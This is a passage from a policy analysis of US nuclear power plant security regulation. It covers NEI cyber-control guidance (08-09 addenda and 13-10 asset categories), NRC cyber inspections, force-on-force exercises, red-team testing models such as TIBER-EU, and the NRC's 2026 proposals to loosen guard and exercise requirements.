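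Account reviews show why plants wanted the flexibility. According to NEI, nobody logs in to most of these devices every month, and accounts may sit idle for up to two years. A rule that disables idle accounts after 31 days could therefore lock out a technician who needs one. For devices without central account management, the addendum replaced the monthly review with one whenever someone accesses the device and could change an account. This is probably an improvement, because the review happens when the risk arises.

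### Three choices for each control

Under section 3.1.6 of Appendix A, a plant decides how to handle each control. It first forms an assessment team with knowledge of computing, plant operations and physical security. The team identifies the critical devices and reviews their existing protection on paper. It then walks through the plant to trace each connection to its end and compare the equipment with the records. Where a physical check is impractical, it can trace the connection electronically. The plant must then use these findings to choose one of three options for every control on every critical device. NEI later shortened this work with a separate guide, NEI 13-10.

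Applying the control needs less analysis than the plant's other options. The plant documents what it has done and verifies that the control is effective, first when it is applied and then usually at least every 24 months. Appendix D gives the plant discretion over how to apply the control, but defines it as applied when there is "high assurance" that the device is adequately protected from the risk in question, so a lockout feature that anyone could bypass would not count.

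To use an alternative to a listed control, a plant must document why it wants the alternative, analyze the device and the proposed measure, confirm that the measure gives the same or greater protection, and then put it in place. As under the NRC's guide, a plant must also look for an alternative if the listed control would do harm.

**A plant can dismiss a control by showing that the attack vector does not exist.** It must analyze the control and document why the vector is absent. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 08-09, Revision 6 Dated April 2010, Addendum 7* cites the NRC's five pathways: physical access, the supply chain, portable media, wired connections and wireless connections. A device with no radio hardware, for example, does not need restrictions on wireless use, and an inspector can confirm that the hardware is absent by looking at the device. But every device has a supplier,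 and someone can always reach it physically, so a plant can rarely dismiss controls for those two pathways.

The template offers these choices for the controls in both appendices, but the guide offers them only for technical controls. The template also drops the guide's condition that the listed control be impossible to implement, and it does not specifically call for an analysis of the steps an attacker could take. The NRC still found Cooper's version of the section comparable to its own, again without deviation. Either the staff considered the differences unimportant, or they expected plants to read the template in light of the guide. Neither explanation would help an inspector reject a weak analysis later, because the plant's binding plan uses the looser wording.

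Addendum 1 further loosened the requirement for alternative controls. The original text required an alternative to "eliminate" the attack vector and protect at least as well as the listed control. The revised text requires only that it mitigate the attack vector. NEI called these changes editorial, arguing that an attack vector always exists and that a plant can only reduce its effects. That is true of some vectors, but the third choice in the same section depends on showing that a vector does not exist. NEI also complained that the old wording excluded measures that give adequate protection. If the new wording admits those measures, the change is substantive.

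There is still a reasonable case for the change. The old test used the listed control as its standard, even where that control contributed little on a particular device, so a plant could fail by offering something slightly weaker but entirely sufficient. The addendum removed the comparison without replacing it, when it would have been better to define "sufficient", for instance by the time an intruder would need.

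### Later addenda and Revision 7

NEI wrote Addendum 1 after a series of 2016 workshops that NRC observers attended. Licensees may adopt its changes without prior approval, subject to the usual test in 10 CFR 50.54(p). The addendum also deleted five technical controls, which would leave 65. One of them called for diverse hardware and software. NEI argued that other design rules already cover diversity, citing the requirement that a plant withstand any single equipment failure. This argument is weak because two identical computers can satisfy that requirement and still share a flaw that lets an attacker disable both.

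The addendum also moved away from testing in favor of assessments. Revision 6 required plants to scan critical devices for vulnerabilities, except where a scan could disrupt the plant. NEI wrote in the addendum that plants were generally unable to scan working control equipment in any meaningful way, and that it had added the requirement without enough thought about the need or the risk. The safety concern is legitimate, since a scan can overload an old controller, but Revision 6 already allowed plants to scan a replica or a vendor's test system instead.

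The NRC released Addenda 2 and 4 in August 2017 and its *Endorsement of Addendum 3, Dated August 2017, to NEI 08-09* (2017) that October. In December 2018, NEI submitted Addendum 7, on how to evaluate and document alternative controls. The NRC's review criteria included that the addendum be technically correct and not make plants' security plans less effective.

NEI then set out to replace Revision 6. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists an October 2022 webinar where NEI was to present its plan for drafting Revision 7, which it intended to submit for approval. A document with that title was circulating by March 2025, when Unified Compliance's *Project 34591* (2025), a compliance-mapping project, began work on it. The project recorded 750 citations in Appendices D and E, which is a better indication of how many separate duties the template contains than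 the number of headings.

Under the *NRC Inspection Manual*, inspectors check each plant against the regulation and that plant's own approved plan, even if the guidance has since been revised.

### Failed logins on an operator's display

Account lockout shows how the three choices work. The NIST control limits consecutive failed logins within a set period. It leaves the number and the period blank, and lets an agency choose whether to lock the account for a while, lock it until an administrator releases it, or delay the next attempt. The NRC carried this into its guide almost unchanged. The template's version, D.1.7, gives the example of locking the account after more than three failed attempts within an hour. Only an authorized person other than the locked-out user can then unlock it, unless the plant uses another way of verifying identity.

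Suppose the device is a control-room display that an operator may need in an emergency. An operator under stress could mistype the password four times and be unable to see the state of a pump until a colleague unlocks the account. An intruder who can reach the login screen could also lock the operator out simply by entering wrong passwords. The plant should conclude that the lockout control could impair a safety function, and section 3.1.6 then forbids applying it. The plant also cannot claim that the attack vector is absent, because someone could stand at the display and guess its password.

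D.1.7 provides an alternative in which the display records every failed login as it happens, and an alarm alerts staff with the right expertise once the failures pass a set number. If the display does not support central logging, NEI's addendum allows the plant to rely on physical protection and oversight by an independent person.

Whether this protects as well as lockout depends on where the display is and whether it is connected to a network. Suppose an intruder types a guess every five seconds, the alarm sounds after the fourth failure, and a guard arrives two minutes later. The intruder has had nearly 30 guesses instead of four. Neither number is enough to find a long random password, but 30 might be enough to find the manufacturer's default. If an intruder could reach the display over a network, a program could try thousands of passwords before anyone responded, and the alternative would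 clearly be weaker than lockout. In a staffed control room without that connection, it may be stronger, because staff would question a stranger at the keyboard after the first attempt.

To answer the question properly, the team has to consider who could reach the display, how quickly they could guess and how soon somebody would stop them. A performance-based requirement would work the same way, and allowing this kind of analysis is a strength of the alternative route. For one control, which isolates a device's security functions from the rest of its software, NEI expected plants to use the alternative most of the time because their equipment typically cannot support the original.

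But the route only partly turns the list into a performance requirement. Under the original text, as under the guide, a plant only has to match the listed control. The revised text refers to the attack, which is closer to a result, but any measure that makes guessing harder could qualify. Both versions also apply to one control on one device at a time, although an attacker who fails to guess the password may restart the display from a USB stick instead.

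A performance requirement for the display would limit how long an intruder can try passwords before staff intervene and how long an operator can be kept from using the display in an emergency. The plant could measure both times on its training simulator, with an employee playing the intruder and no risk to the reactor. Under Section 3.1.6, the plant can use a written analysis instead.

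## NEI 13-10: applying the list device by device

A plant has to decide how to handle every listed control on every critical digital asset, such as the control for failed logins on an operator's display. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2017), known as NEI 13-10, says the industry expected only "small handfuls" of assets to need this treatment when it wrote its template. Plants, even those with no digital safety systems, then identified many hundreds or even thousands. NEI wrote the guide to make the work manageable, mainly by sorting devices according to what would happen if an attacker took them over.

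### The size of the job

The NRC's James Beardsley (2020), in *U.S. Cyber Security Experiences*, put the number of controls in each plant's plan at about 140. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, licensees have identified thousands of assets at each reactor. A plant with 2,000 of them would face this many decisions:

2,000 assets × 140 controls = 280,000

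If the plant had only 20 assets, which is a generous handful, it would face 2,800.

The larger figure overstates the number of separate assessments because some controls cover the whole site, but the template's 70 technical controls are harder to share across devices. One commenter told the NRC that a plant had to document an assessment of every asset against them, even assets that could not cause core damage. That makes 140,000 entries for the same plant. At five minutes each, which is probably too low, the first round would take about 11,700 hours, or nearly six years of work for one person.

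The cost is uncertain because the NRC conceded that its 2009 estimate was too low but gave neither a corrected amount nor a number of staff hours. The work also continues after the first round, since a plant must assess all its critical assets for known vulnerabilities, old and new. Beardsley reported that this produced a large backlog, which became more manageable once the NRC and the industry agreed on how to prioritize vulnerabilities. Inspectors also found many assessments incomplete or too imprecise to support the protections a plant had chosen, so staff had to do more research during inspections.

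### Sorting devices by consequence

Under NEI 13-10, the team asks what each asset does, what a compromise would lead to, and whether staff could respond in time. It then puts the asset in one of four categories:

| Category | What qualifies an asset | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | It supports only emergency functions, and the plant has an independent way to perform them in time | Four baseline protections |
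| Balance of plant | It is on the electricity-generating side and could upset the reactor, but has no safety role | Seven baseline protections, plus six listed controls if a compromise could trip the reactor (shut it down suddenly) |
| Indirect | Staff would detect a compromise and compensate before it harmed a safety or security function | Seven baseline protections |
| Direct | Everything else | The full list |

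The seven baseline protections are:

- a location inside the plant's guarded area, or equivalent physical controls
- no wireless networking
- an air gap or a one-way device between the asset and outside networks
- control of portable media
- review of any change to the asset
- regular checks that the equipment works
- continued monitoring of the baseline itself

Emergency preparedness assets need only the last four, which makes sense because a telephone system that cannot reach the outside world is useless in an emergency.

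An asset with several functions goes in the most consequential category that applies. Assets are treated as direct by default, so the team never has to prove that one is direct. This is a sensible precaution because a device that nobody has analyzed gets the full list.

According to Beardsley, most assets were classified as indirect and needed only about 10 percent of the controls required for a safety or security asset. If a share *p* of a plant's assets is indirect, a fraction 1 − 0.9*p* of the original work remains. Of the 280,000 decisions, 154,000 remain if half the assets are indirect, and 53,200 remain if 90 percent are. The saving therefore depends heavily on how the team classifies assets, and the plant has a strong financial reason to classify them as indirect.

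Grouping reduces the work on direct assets. A team can assess devices with substantially similar features together and note any differences. If 200 direct assets fell into 20 groups, the team would write 20 full assessments, although it would still have to confirm that each device matched its group. The team can also credit a control that covers many devices at once, or protection that one device receives from another. The Nuclear Energy Institute also encouraged plants to share classifications, so that one plant's classification of a particular model of pressure transmitter could be reused by others, but it warned that devices with the same model number may have different digital capabilities. Sharing can also spread a mistake in one assessment to every plant that relies on it.

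### One device of each kind

**Dose software (emergency preparedness).** In one of NEI's worked examples, a plant uses a program to estimate the radiation dose that people nearby would receive after a release. The program has no other function, and trained staff can make the estimate by hand with portable instruments. Running the program offline does not count as an independent method because it needs the same workstations. Emergency drills would reveal a program that failed to run, but not necessarily one that gave wrong answers, so the example has staff enter a test case with a known answer before each use. This should catch crude tampering, though malicious code that recognized the test case could still pass it.

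**A feedwater valve controller (balance of plant).** This device controls the flow of water that the plant turns into steam. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Control Assessments* (2014), the guide's second revision, listed such controllers as direct assets. The 2017 list omits them, so a controller with no safety role can probably go in the balance-of-plant category. The plant then doesn't have to calculate how quickly staff would detect a compromise. NEI reasoned that existing accident analysis covers failures of such equipment, that operators know how to respond, and that safety equipment is separate. But since a compromise could trip the reactor, the controller also needs six listed controls where it can support them, including account lockout.

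**A backup valve indicator (indirect).** A commenter on NEI's petition complained that inspectors treated these indicators as critical, which added hundreds of devices to the program. To class one as indirect, the team must show that a false reading would not itself harm a safety or security function and that operators do not rely on this indicator alone. The team must also work out how long staff have to notice a false reading and respond. If a false reading could lead to harm after eight hours, a daily check would be too infrequent, but a check every four hours might be enough if staff could correct the problem in the remaining four.

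**The governor on an emergency diesel generator** controls the speed of an engine that powers safety equipment when the grid fails. An attacker who controlled it could disable a safety function, so it stays in the direct category. The team looks for a matching class in the ready-made assessment tables in NEI 13-10. The tables show which technical controls the device itself needs, which the site can apply centrally, which an alternative can replace, and which do not apply, with a reason for each. The plant then handles the controls under the three-way choice in its own plan.

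NEI 13-10 also tells teams not to use redundancy to justify putting an asset in a lower category. This rule is hard to reconcile with the test for indicators, which counts an indicator as indirect partly because operators have another source of information. If both sources run the same software, an attacker might falsify both.

The time limit for indirect assets is the closest the guide comes to a measurable performance requirement. However, the plant only has to justify in writing that staff would meet it, and doesn't have to check this with a mock intrusion. The limit also doesn't apply to direct assets, where a slow response would matter most.

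### Equal protection with fewer controls

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) could make these changes without an amendment to section 73.54 because the rule does not specify how many controls an asset needs. Plants' plans already allowed alternatives that provide protection equal to the listed controls. NEI argued that the baseline meets this standard for an asset outside the direct category because the baseline and the asset's limited consequences together provide as much protection as the full set of technical controls.

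This is doubtful if "protection" means how hard the device is to break into, because the backup indicator is no harder to hack when a false reading would do little harm. The argument works better if "protection" means protecting the plant's safety function, which can survive the loss of a minor device. NEI 13-10 in effect adopted this second meaning, so a uniform list became one that varies with consequences. Section 73.110, a later rule, starts from consequences in the regulation itself.

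NEI revised the guide repeatedly as plants gained experience:

| Revision | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 2014 | Separated direct from indirect assets |
| 1 | 2014 | Added a form and worked examples |
| 2 | December 2014 | Added ready-made assessments for classes of direct assets |
| 3 and 4 | By early 2017 | Simplified the treatment of some balance-of-plant assets and added device classes |
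| 5 | February 2017 | Set out the four categories more clearly |
| 6 | August 2017 | Followed the NRC's objections to Revision 5 |
| 7 | October 2021 | Combined four white papers on how to identify and protect assets |

The NRC objected to Revision 5 mainly because NEI had replaced "safety" with "safety-related", which has a narrower technical meaning in nuclear regulation. In the NRC's *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 5* (2017), the staff warned that plants would then leave some equipment they rely on in an accident out of the direct category. This one-word change could have moved important equipment from the full list of controls to the baseline. The staff wanted the direct category to include any equipment needed to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down safely, or limit the consequences of an accident. The NRC accepted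 Revision 6 that September, according to its *NRC Endorsement of NEI 13-10* (2017).

Revision 7 changed the balance-of-plant category most visibly. William Gross of NEI explained in *Endorsement of NEI White Paper* (2020) that plants disagreed about which devices could "affect reactivity". Some counted only a change of more than 20 percent in the reactor's thermal power, while others counted any uncontrolled change. NEI proposed to drop the six extra controls and to count a device only if its compromise would cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance that cut the plant's electrical output to zero within 15 minutes. The NRC accepted this white paper and three others, and in 2022 it accepted the whole revision (Michele Sampson, 2022, *NRC Review of NEI 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 7*).

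The new test is clearer and considerably less burdensome. In Revision 2, a device that could change output by 300 megawatts within 15 minutes was a direct asset. But the 15-minute limit comes from the power grid's reliability standards and was designed to show whether the grid would be harmed. A disturbance that left the plant generating some power could still challenge the reactor. NEI maintained that the change would not affect nuclear safety, since other questions screen devices with a safety role.

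### The dispute over diverted effort

In 2014, NEI also petitioned the NRC to narrow the scope of the rule itself. Of the 19 comments the NRC received, 15 supported the petition and two opposed it. The NRC denied the petition in August 2021, concluding that revised guidance could deal with the problem without a new rule.

The industry argued that work on unimportant devices takes money and skilled staff away from important ones. Commenters said the requirements competed with plant modifications that could improve safety and reliability, and that much of the work produced no measurable gain in security. The NRC argued mainly that attackers can reach important devices through minor ones. It also warned that an attack on unprotected emergency communications might prevent a plant from alerting emergency responders. The agency added that a plant needs no extra controls on a critical asset if the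 plant's own analysis shows that existing measures already protect it.

Both sides had reasonable arguments but offered little evidence. As the NRC summarized them, the comments included no specific example of a safety improvement that a plant had delayed. The NRC did not estimate how much the extra work had improved security. Its argument about attack routes is a good reason to protect minor devices, but not to give them every control on the list. The baseline in NEI 13-10 fits that argument fairly well because it concentrates on wireless links, network connections and portable media, which an attacker might use to get from a minor device to an important one.

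### The 2019 assessment

In January 2019 the NRC began assessing its cyber program and asked people inside and outside the agency what they had learned. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019), the main area for improvement was how plants identify critical digital assets. In *Nuclear Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment Next Steps and Action Plan*, Shana Helton (2019), who directed the responsible division, told NRC staff to start revising the treatment of emergency preparedness assets immediately. Helton also wanted a more performance-based inspection program with performance indicators, and cautioned staff against changes that would create unreasonable risk.

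The resulting plan covered all four groups of assets that Revision 7 later addressed and called for guidance on what makes a good assessment. Beardsley reported that the industry had also proposed performance testing to inform inspections. The plan included a review of the roughly 140 controls, to change or delete unnecessary ones. The near-term part had a target of June 2020, but the long-term part had no date and was labeled "Industry Low Priority" (Beardsley, *2019 Cyber Security Assessment Action Plan*, 2019). One plausible reason is that a long list matters less to a plant once most of its devices are exempt from it.

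### How often to check

Plants also found that some routine checks could damage the equipment they were meant to protect. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Ongoing Monitoring and Assessment* (2023) describes several cases. At one site, someone plugged a keyboard into an aging computer to check its settings and broke the port. Another system needed a restart for each password change, and restarts sometimes caused a fault that staff could fix only by restoring from a backup. An engineer elsewhere recorded a new password incorrectly and then left the company, so the plant later had to take the device out of service to reset it. These cases are at least some evidence that security controls can make digital assets less effective, though the NRC had said when it denied the petition that it knew of no operating experience of this.

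NEI advised plants to schedule disruptive checks during regular maintenance and to document why the longer interval between checks is acceptable. A plant might cite a locked cabinet, a constantly staffed room, or a monitoring system that would raise an alarm if someone changed the device. Intervals longer than the normal maintenance cycle should be very rare, for instance where high radiation makes it unsafe to enter the area.

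This is reasonable for password changes on an isolated device, which add little security and carry some risk. It is riskier for checks for unauthorized changes. One of NEI's examples is a digital speed controller that staff normally work on only during refueling outages, which are typically 18 to 24 months apart. If the plant checks the controller's settings only during outages, an intruder's change could go unnoticed for most of that time unless an alarm or another test reveals it. A locked cabinet makes tampering harder but does not help staff discover a change made before it was locked.

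## Force-on-force exercises: testing protection against a specified attacker

A plant can justify its cyber defenses with a written analysis. For armed attack, the NRC also stages mock assaults, in which a trained team tries to reach the plant's safety equipment and the guards try to stop it. These "force-on-force" exercises are the closest thing in nuclear security to a direct measurement of performance. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to conduct them at least once every three years and to simulate the plant's specified attacker, the design basis threat, as closely as practicable.

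### How an exercise works

The mock attackers try to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. If a vital pump has a backup, for example, they have to reach both. They carry weapons that fire blanks and laser equipment that registers hits, and they simulate explosions. A second shift of guards stays out of the exercise to protect the plant.

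The NRC described the preparations in a background paper for its commissioners in February 2026. Inspectors spend a week touring the plant, studying how the guards plan to defend it, and playing through attacks on a tabletop. They work with advisers from US Special Operations Command to write scenarios that test the weak points they found. The attack team then has two weeks to plan and rehearse. Meanwhile, the plant prepares instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise. It can also object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. The guards therefore know roughly when the mock attack will come, which they would not know in a real attack.

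The industry supplies the attackers. NEI manages one of the two teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, so inspectors and the military advisers supervise the teams, and the NRC provides the laser equipment and has traditionally written the scenarios with little input from the plant. Control over the scenarios is probably the most important of these safeguards, because a team that answers to the industry has little reason to look for an embarrassing way into a plant. Inspectors can write that route into the scenario.

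### Results

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the outcomes for 2025, when the agency held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility:

| Outcome | Meaning at a power plant | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
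| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of it | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so inspectors could not judge the result | 0 |

The NRC canceled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in federal funding. Two failures in 33 is a rate of 6 percent, but with so few exercises the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 20 percent. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, and never more than two in a year.

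Plants did much worse in an earlier program, which had tested 57 of them by 1998. Guards at 27 of them (47 percent) failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand, according to Edwin Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security. By his account, the NRC shut the program down in 1998 under industry pressure and revived it after staff took their objections to the press. The NRC was about to let plants run their own exercises when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made that politically impossible.

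Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail the exercises each year. The NRC's counts suggest the lower end of that range, since it tests about a third of the plants each year and, on average, one fails.

The NRC graded all eight recent failures "Green", meaning very low security significance. That is a strange grade for an exercise in which the attackers simulated destroying every target necessary to cause a meltdown. NRC staff correctly argue that simulations and time-outs can distort the result, but not all of the distortions favor the attackers.

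The exercises are useful even when the failure rate is low. According to the NRC's background paper, they still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans, even at plants that have already had many inspections and exercises. For example, after watching guards move and pick targets, inspectors advised plants on how to keep guards from shooting one another.

### What cyber inspectors check

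Plants do not have to undergo a comparable test of their networks. In 2019 the NRC's Inspector General found that cyber inspections took account of risk but were not yet fully performance-based, and recommended that the agency develop measures, such as testing or log analysis, that plants could use to show that their programs remained effective. The inspection procedure has included a performance-testing option since at least December 2021, but plants can still decline it.

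Without that option, the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) mainly directs inspectors to check controls against the plant's own cyber security plan, which follows the NEI template at 54 of the 55 operating plants. Two inspectors and a specialist spend a week at the site every three years and examine three important systems. They check, for instance, that the plant maintains the boundaries between its network levels, restricts portable media, and reviews the security effects of a change before making it. They also confirm that the plant has analyzed the effectiveness of its controls, usually within the past 24 months, but they do not measure effectiveness themselves.

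A plant can choose performance testing, in which it attacks a virtual copy of its network while the NRC observes. A satisfactory test reduces the planned inspection from about 70 hours to 45. The plant must document its results, the copy must reasonably match the real network, and the attack must be a realistic challenge. Several plants may share a test facility if each shows that the tested configuration represents its own network.

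The procedure doesn't define success, though. It sets no maximum time for detecting the intruder and doesn't specify the intruder's skill. It calls for more inspection if the test fails to show that the controls work, but each inspection team has to decide what counts as failure. The procedure also keeps weaknesses that the plant finds in its own tests out of the inspection report. This gives the plant a reason to test honestly, but it also means there is no public record like the one for armed exercises.

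Plants may also submit performance metrics. Most count procedural lapses, such as late removal of a former employee's login or missed virus scans. One is closer to an outcome because it counts the times malicious code passed a boundary device undetected. But a plant can count only the cases it discovered some other way, so a plant with poor monitoring could report a better number than one with good monitoring.

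In 2025 cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, from 26 inspections. The NRC expects the number to fall as programs mature. A fall would suggest that plants are complying better, but not necessarily that they are more secure.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the program "fundamentally robust" and able to adapt to new threats. The auditors meant that the NRC had qualified inspectors, sound processes and enough resources, so their verdict covers the inspections, not the plants' defenses. They also found that unclear guidance on evaluating controls had led to inconsistent interpretations. Eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cyber inspectors had less than a year's experience. The agency is nevertheless cutting cyber inspections from 27 a year to 19 by visiting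 each plant every three years instead of every two.

Incident reports cannot make up for the lack of tests. The NRC noted in June 2026 that no licensee had ever made a notification under 10 CFR 73.77, its separate rule for cyber events. That is a fair reason to fold the rule into the older reporting channels, as the NRC proposes.

The lack of notifications doesn't show how many attacks occurred, because a plant could mistake a sabotaged controller for a broken one and report an equipment failure. In an exercise, the NRC at least knows how many attacks there were.

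### Cyber exercises against the design basis threat

The main argument for a cyber exercise is that it would test a plant's controls together. A plant might satisfy inspectors that it scans portable media, monitors its network and trains its staff, yet an intruder could still succeed because the alarm goes to a desk that nobody staffs at night. An inspector checking one control at a time could easily miss that gap, but an exercise held at night would expose it.

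An exercise would also require the NRC to specify details that its public description of the cyber threat leaves open, such as the attackers' skill and how much time they have. The NRC could keep these details from the public, but testers would need them.

There are four serious objections:

- **A test could damage live safety systems.** A test bed, meaning a replica of the equipment or a virtual copy of the network, removes the danger but contains only the weaknesses that its builders knew to copy. It will not have the forgotten modem, or the technician who charges a phone from a control computer. Testers can look for some of these at the real plant without touching safety equipment, for instance by giving a technician a memory stick with a harmless test file and seeing whether the scanning station catches it.
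- **Attackers adapt.** Armed attackers adapt too, but the design basis threat limits their numbers and weapons. An intruder can search for months for a software flaw that no tester knew about. Testers can allow for this by assuming that the first barrier has already failed. They start inside the network, and the plant measures how far they get before staff notice.
- **The testers may be weaker than the real adversary.** A team with three weeks and publicly available tools may fail where an intelligence service with a year would succeed. Giving the testers network diagrams and a working login makes up for some of the missing time, but it cannot supply skills they lack.
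- **Results expire.** A concrete barrier will be about as strong next month as it is today, but a controller may not be if someone publishes a flaw in it tomorrow. A plant with a test bed can repeat its tests after every important change, which would be more useful than one elaborate exercise every three years.

These objections are good reasons not to copy the armed exercises exactly, but they only weakly support relying on written analysis alone. An analyst also has to guess what a capable attacker would do, and written analysis never tests that guess.

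European financial regulators already require test attacks on live systems. The European Central Bank published a common method for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect for financial firms in January 2025, requires firms that authorities select to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years.

Under this approach, each test has its own description of the attacker. An outside intelligence provider studies which groups are likely to target a particular bank and develops attack scenarios from their methods. A "red team", meaning testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, then imitates those groups for at least 12 weeks. It attacks the live systems that support the bank's critical functions, and only a few people inside the bank know about the test. If the red team gets stuck, those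 people can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the test still reaches the inner defenses. Afterward, attackers and defenders review the test together and the bank plans its repairs, but the test has no pass mark.

The design basis threat gives all plants of the same type one standard, so a regulator can say that a plant failed, but that standard can fall behind what attackers do. The financial method keeps up better, but banks that face different imitated attackers can't readily compare their results and have no fixed standard to meet. A nuclear regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum level of skill, time and access for the attacker and using current intelligence to choose the attacker's methods. Testers could attack a plant's live office network, as they do at a bank, and attack a replica of the equipment that protects the reactor.

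### What 20 failed attacks would prove

Suppose a plant did hold cyber exercises, and 20 independent attacks all failed. If each attack had the same chance *p* of success, the probability of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)^20. The usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

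So 20 failed attacks are still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 1 percent, the plant would need 299 attacks without a success.

Armed exercises give far less evidence about any one plant. If a plant defends itself successfully in two exercises over three years, the upper limit on its chance of failing is still 78 percent. With only one successful defense, the limit is 95 percent. The combined record of all plants gives more evidence, but only about the average plant.

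Real tests are weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the tests are independent and that the attack stays equally difficult. If the same team uses the same methods in 20 tests and doesn't know about a particular flaw, it will miss that flaw every time, and the 20 tests may provide little more evidence than one. The network also changes between tests, so the early results describe an older version of it. Finally, the formula estimates only the testers' chance of success, and a more capable attacker who picks the weakest route could have a much better chance.

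A successful test attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a single success shows that a route into the plant exists, provided the test was realistic. Exercises are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying that a plant is secure, and they need testers who are determined to get in.

### Plant-run exercises

The NRC has begun to give plants more control over the armed exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed letting plants write their own scenarios. The NRC would choose the target set, the route of attack and the attackers' characteristics, and would approve the finished scenario. The staff also proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treating a lost exercise as a regulatory finding in itself. They argued that the labels had created a "win or lose"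 mindset and disputes over scenarios, when the aim should be to find and correct weaknesses.

That argument has some merit, since the weaknesses are the most useful thing an exercise produces. But without the labels, the NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer give formal outcomes, so outsiders will not be able to calculate a failure rate or tell whether plants are slipping back toward the 47 percent of the 1990s.

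The staff also planned two changes to the attacks. A scoring system that the industry is developing would limit how many of the design basis attacker's capabilities a scenario can combine. The NRC would also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow, unwatched openings, and assess those routes in other inspections. The staff conceded that the limit might create a "perception" that exercises don't test the full threat, which would be correct if the limit ever excluded a combination that the design basis threat allows.

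Carrie Safford, the Commission's secretary, conveyed the commissioners' decision in April 2026. They approved the new treatment of outcomes and the larger role for plants. The staff had also wanted two NRC exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow route, but the commissioners kept the number at one. The NRC will also inspect one plant-run exercise. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe one plant-run exercise and conduct none of its own.

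Lyman calls this last step "legally dubious" and notes that the staff had not offered it as an option. The statute requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and the NRC could argue that it conducts the evaluation even if the plant conducts the exercise. The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest is harder to avoid. According to the NRC, its three safeguards against such conflicts are an independent attack team, standard laser equipment and scenarios that the agency writes, and it uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise. The agency has until June 2028 to explain what will replace them.

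### Fewer required responders and drills

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the requirements for the guards as well:

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the plant determines it needs |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's participation in a full exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |

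Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC justified the reductions by saying that plants have mature training programs and that their guards have consistently shown the necessary skills. It added that full exercises use the most resources and are only one part of a broader program. It presented the end of the ten-responder minimum as a move from a prescriptive rule to a performance-based one. In the NRC's press release (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh argued that existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

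UCS responded the same day with *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), in which Lyman argued that the aim was simply to save owners money on security staff. Lyman's main objection to the staffing changes was that a plant could dismiss its armed responders and rely entirely on local police, who may be delayed by other emergencies and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. The statement omits that a plant would need the Commission's prior approval to do this. The worry about delay is still reasonable, because a target set may be destroyed before outside help arrives. The statement does not discuss the cuts to drills and exercises, but in September Lyman warned that the NRC was weakening its oversight just as drones and AI-assisted cyber attacks were increasing the threat.

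Dropping the minimum of ten guards is defensible on its own. Ten may be too few at a sprawling site and too many at a compact one with strong barriers, and a headcount doesn't measure how well the guards fight. But an inspector can check a headcount on any day of the year. If a plant decides that seven guards are enough, the best way to check is to stage a mock attack with seven on duty. A performance standard therefore needs more testing than the rule it replaces, or at least better testing, but the NRC proposes to reduce the amount of testing.

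The good record the agency relies on is also poor evidence of how guards would perform after three years without a full exercise, because they built it while taking part in one every year. Under the proposal, a new guard could work for almost three years before facing a full mock attack. In April the Commission told its staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to see with fewer exercises and no formal outcomes.

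New reactors have no such record, and the NRC asked for comments on whether the reductions should apply to them. The reductions probably shouldn't apply at first. A new plant could earn fewer drills by doing well in NRC-run exercises. Any plant that wants fewer than ten responders could first show in one of those exercises that the smaller force can win.

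## Section 73.110: the 2026 rule that starts from consequences

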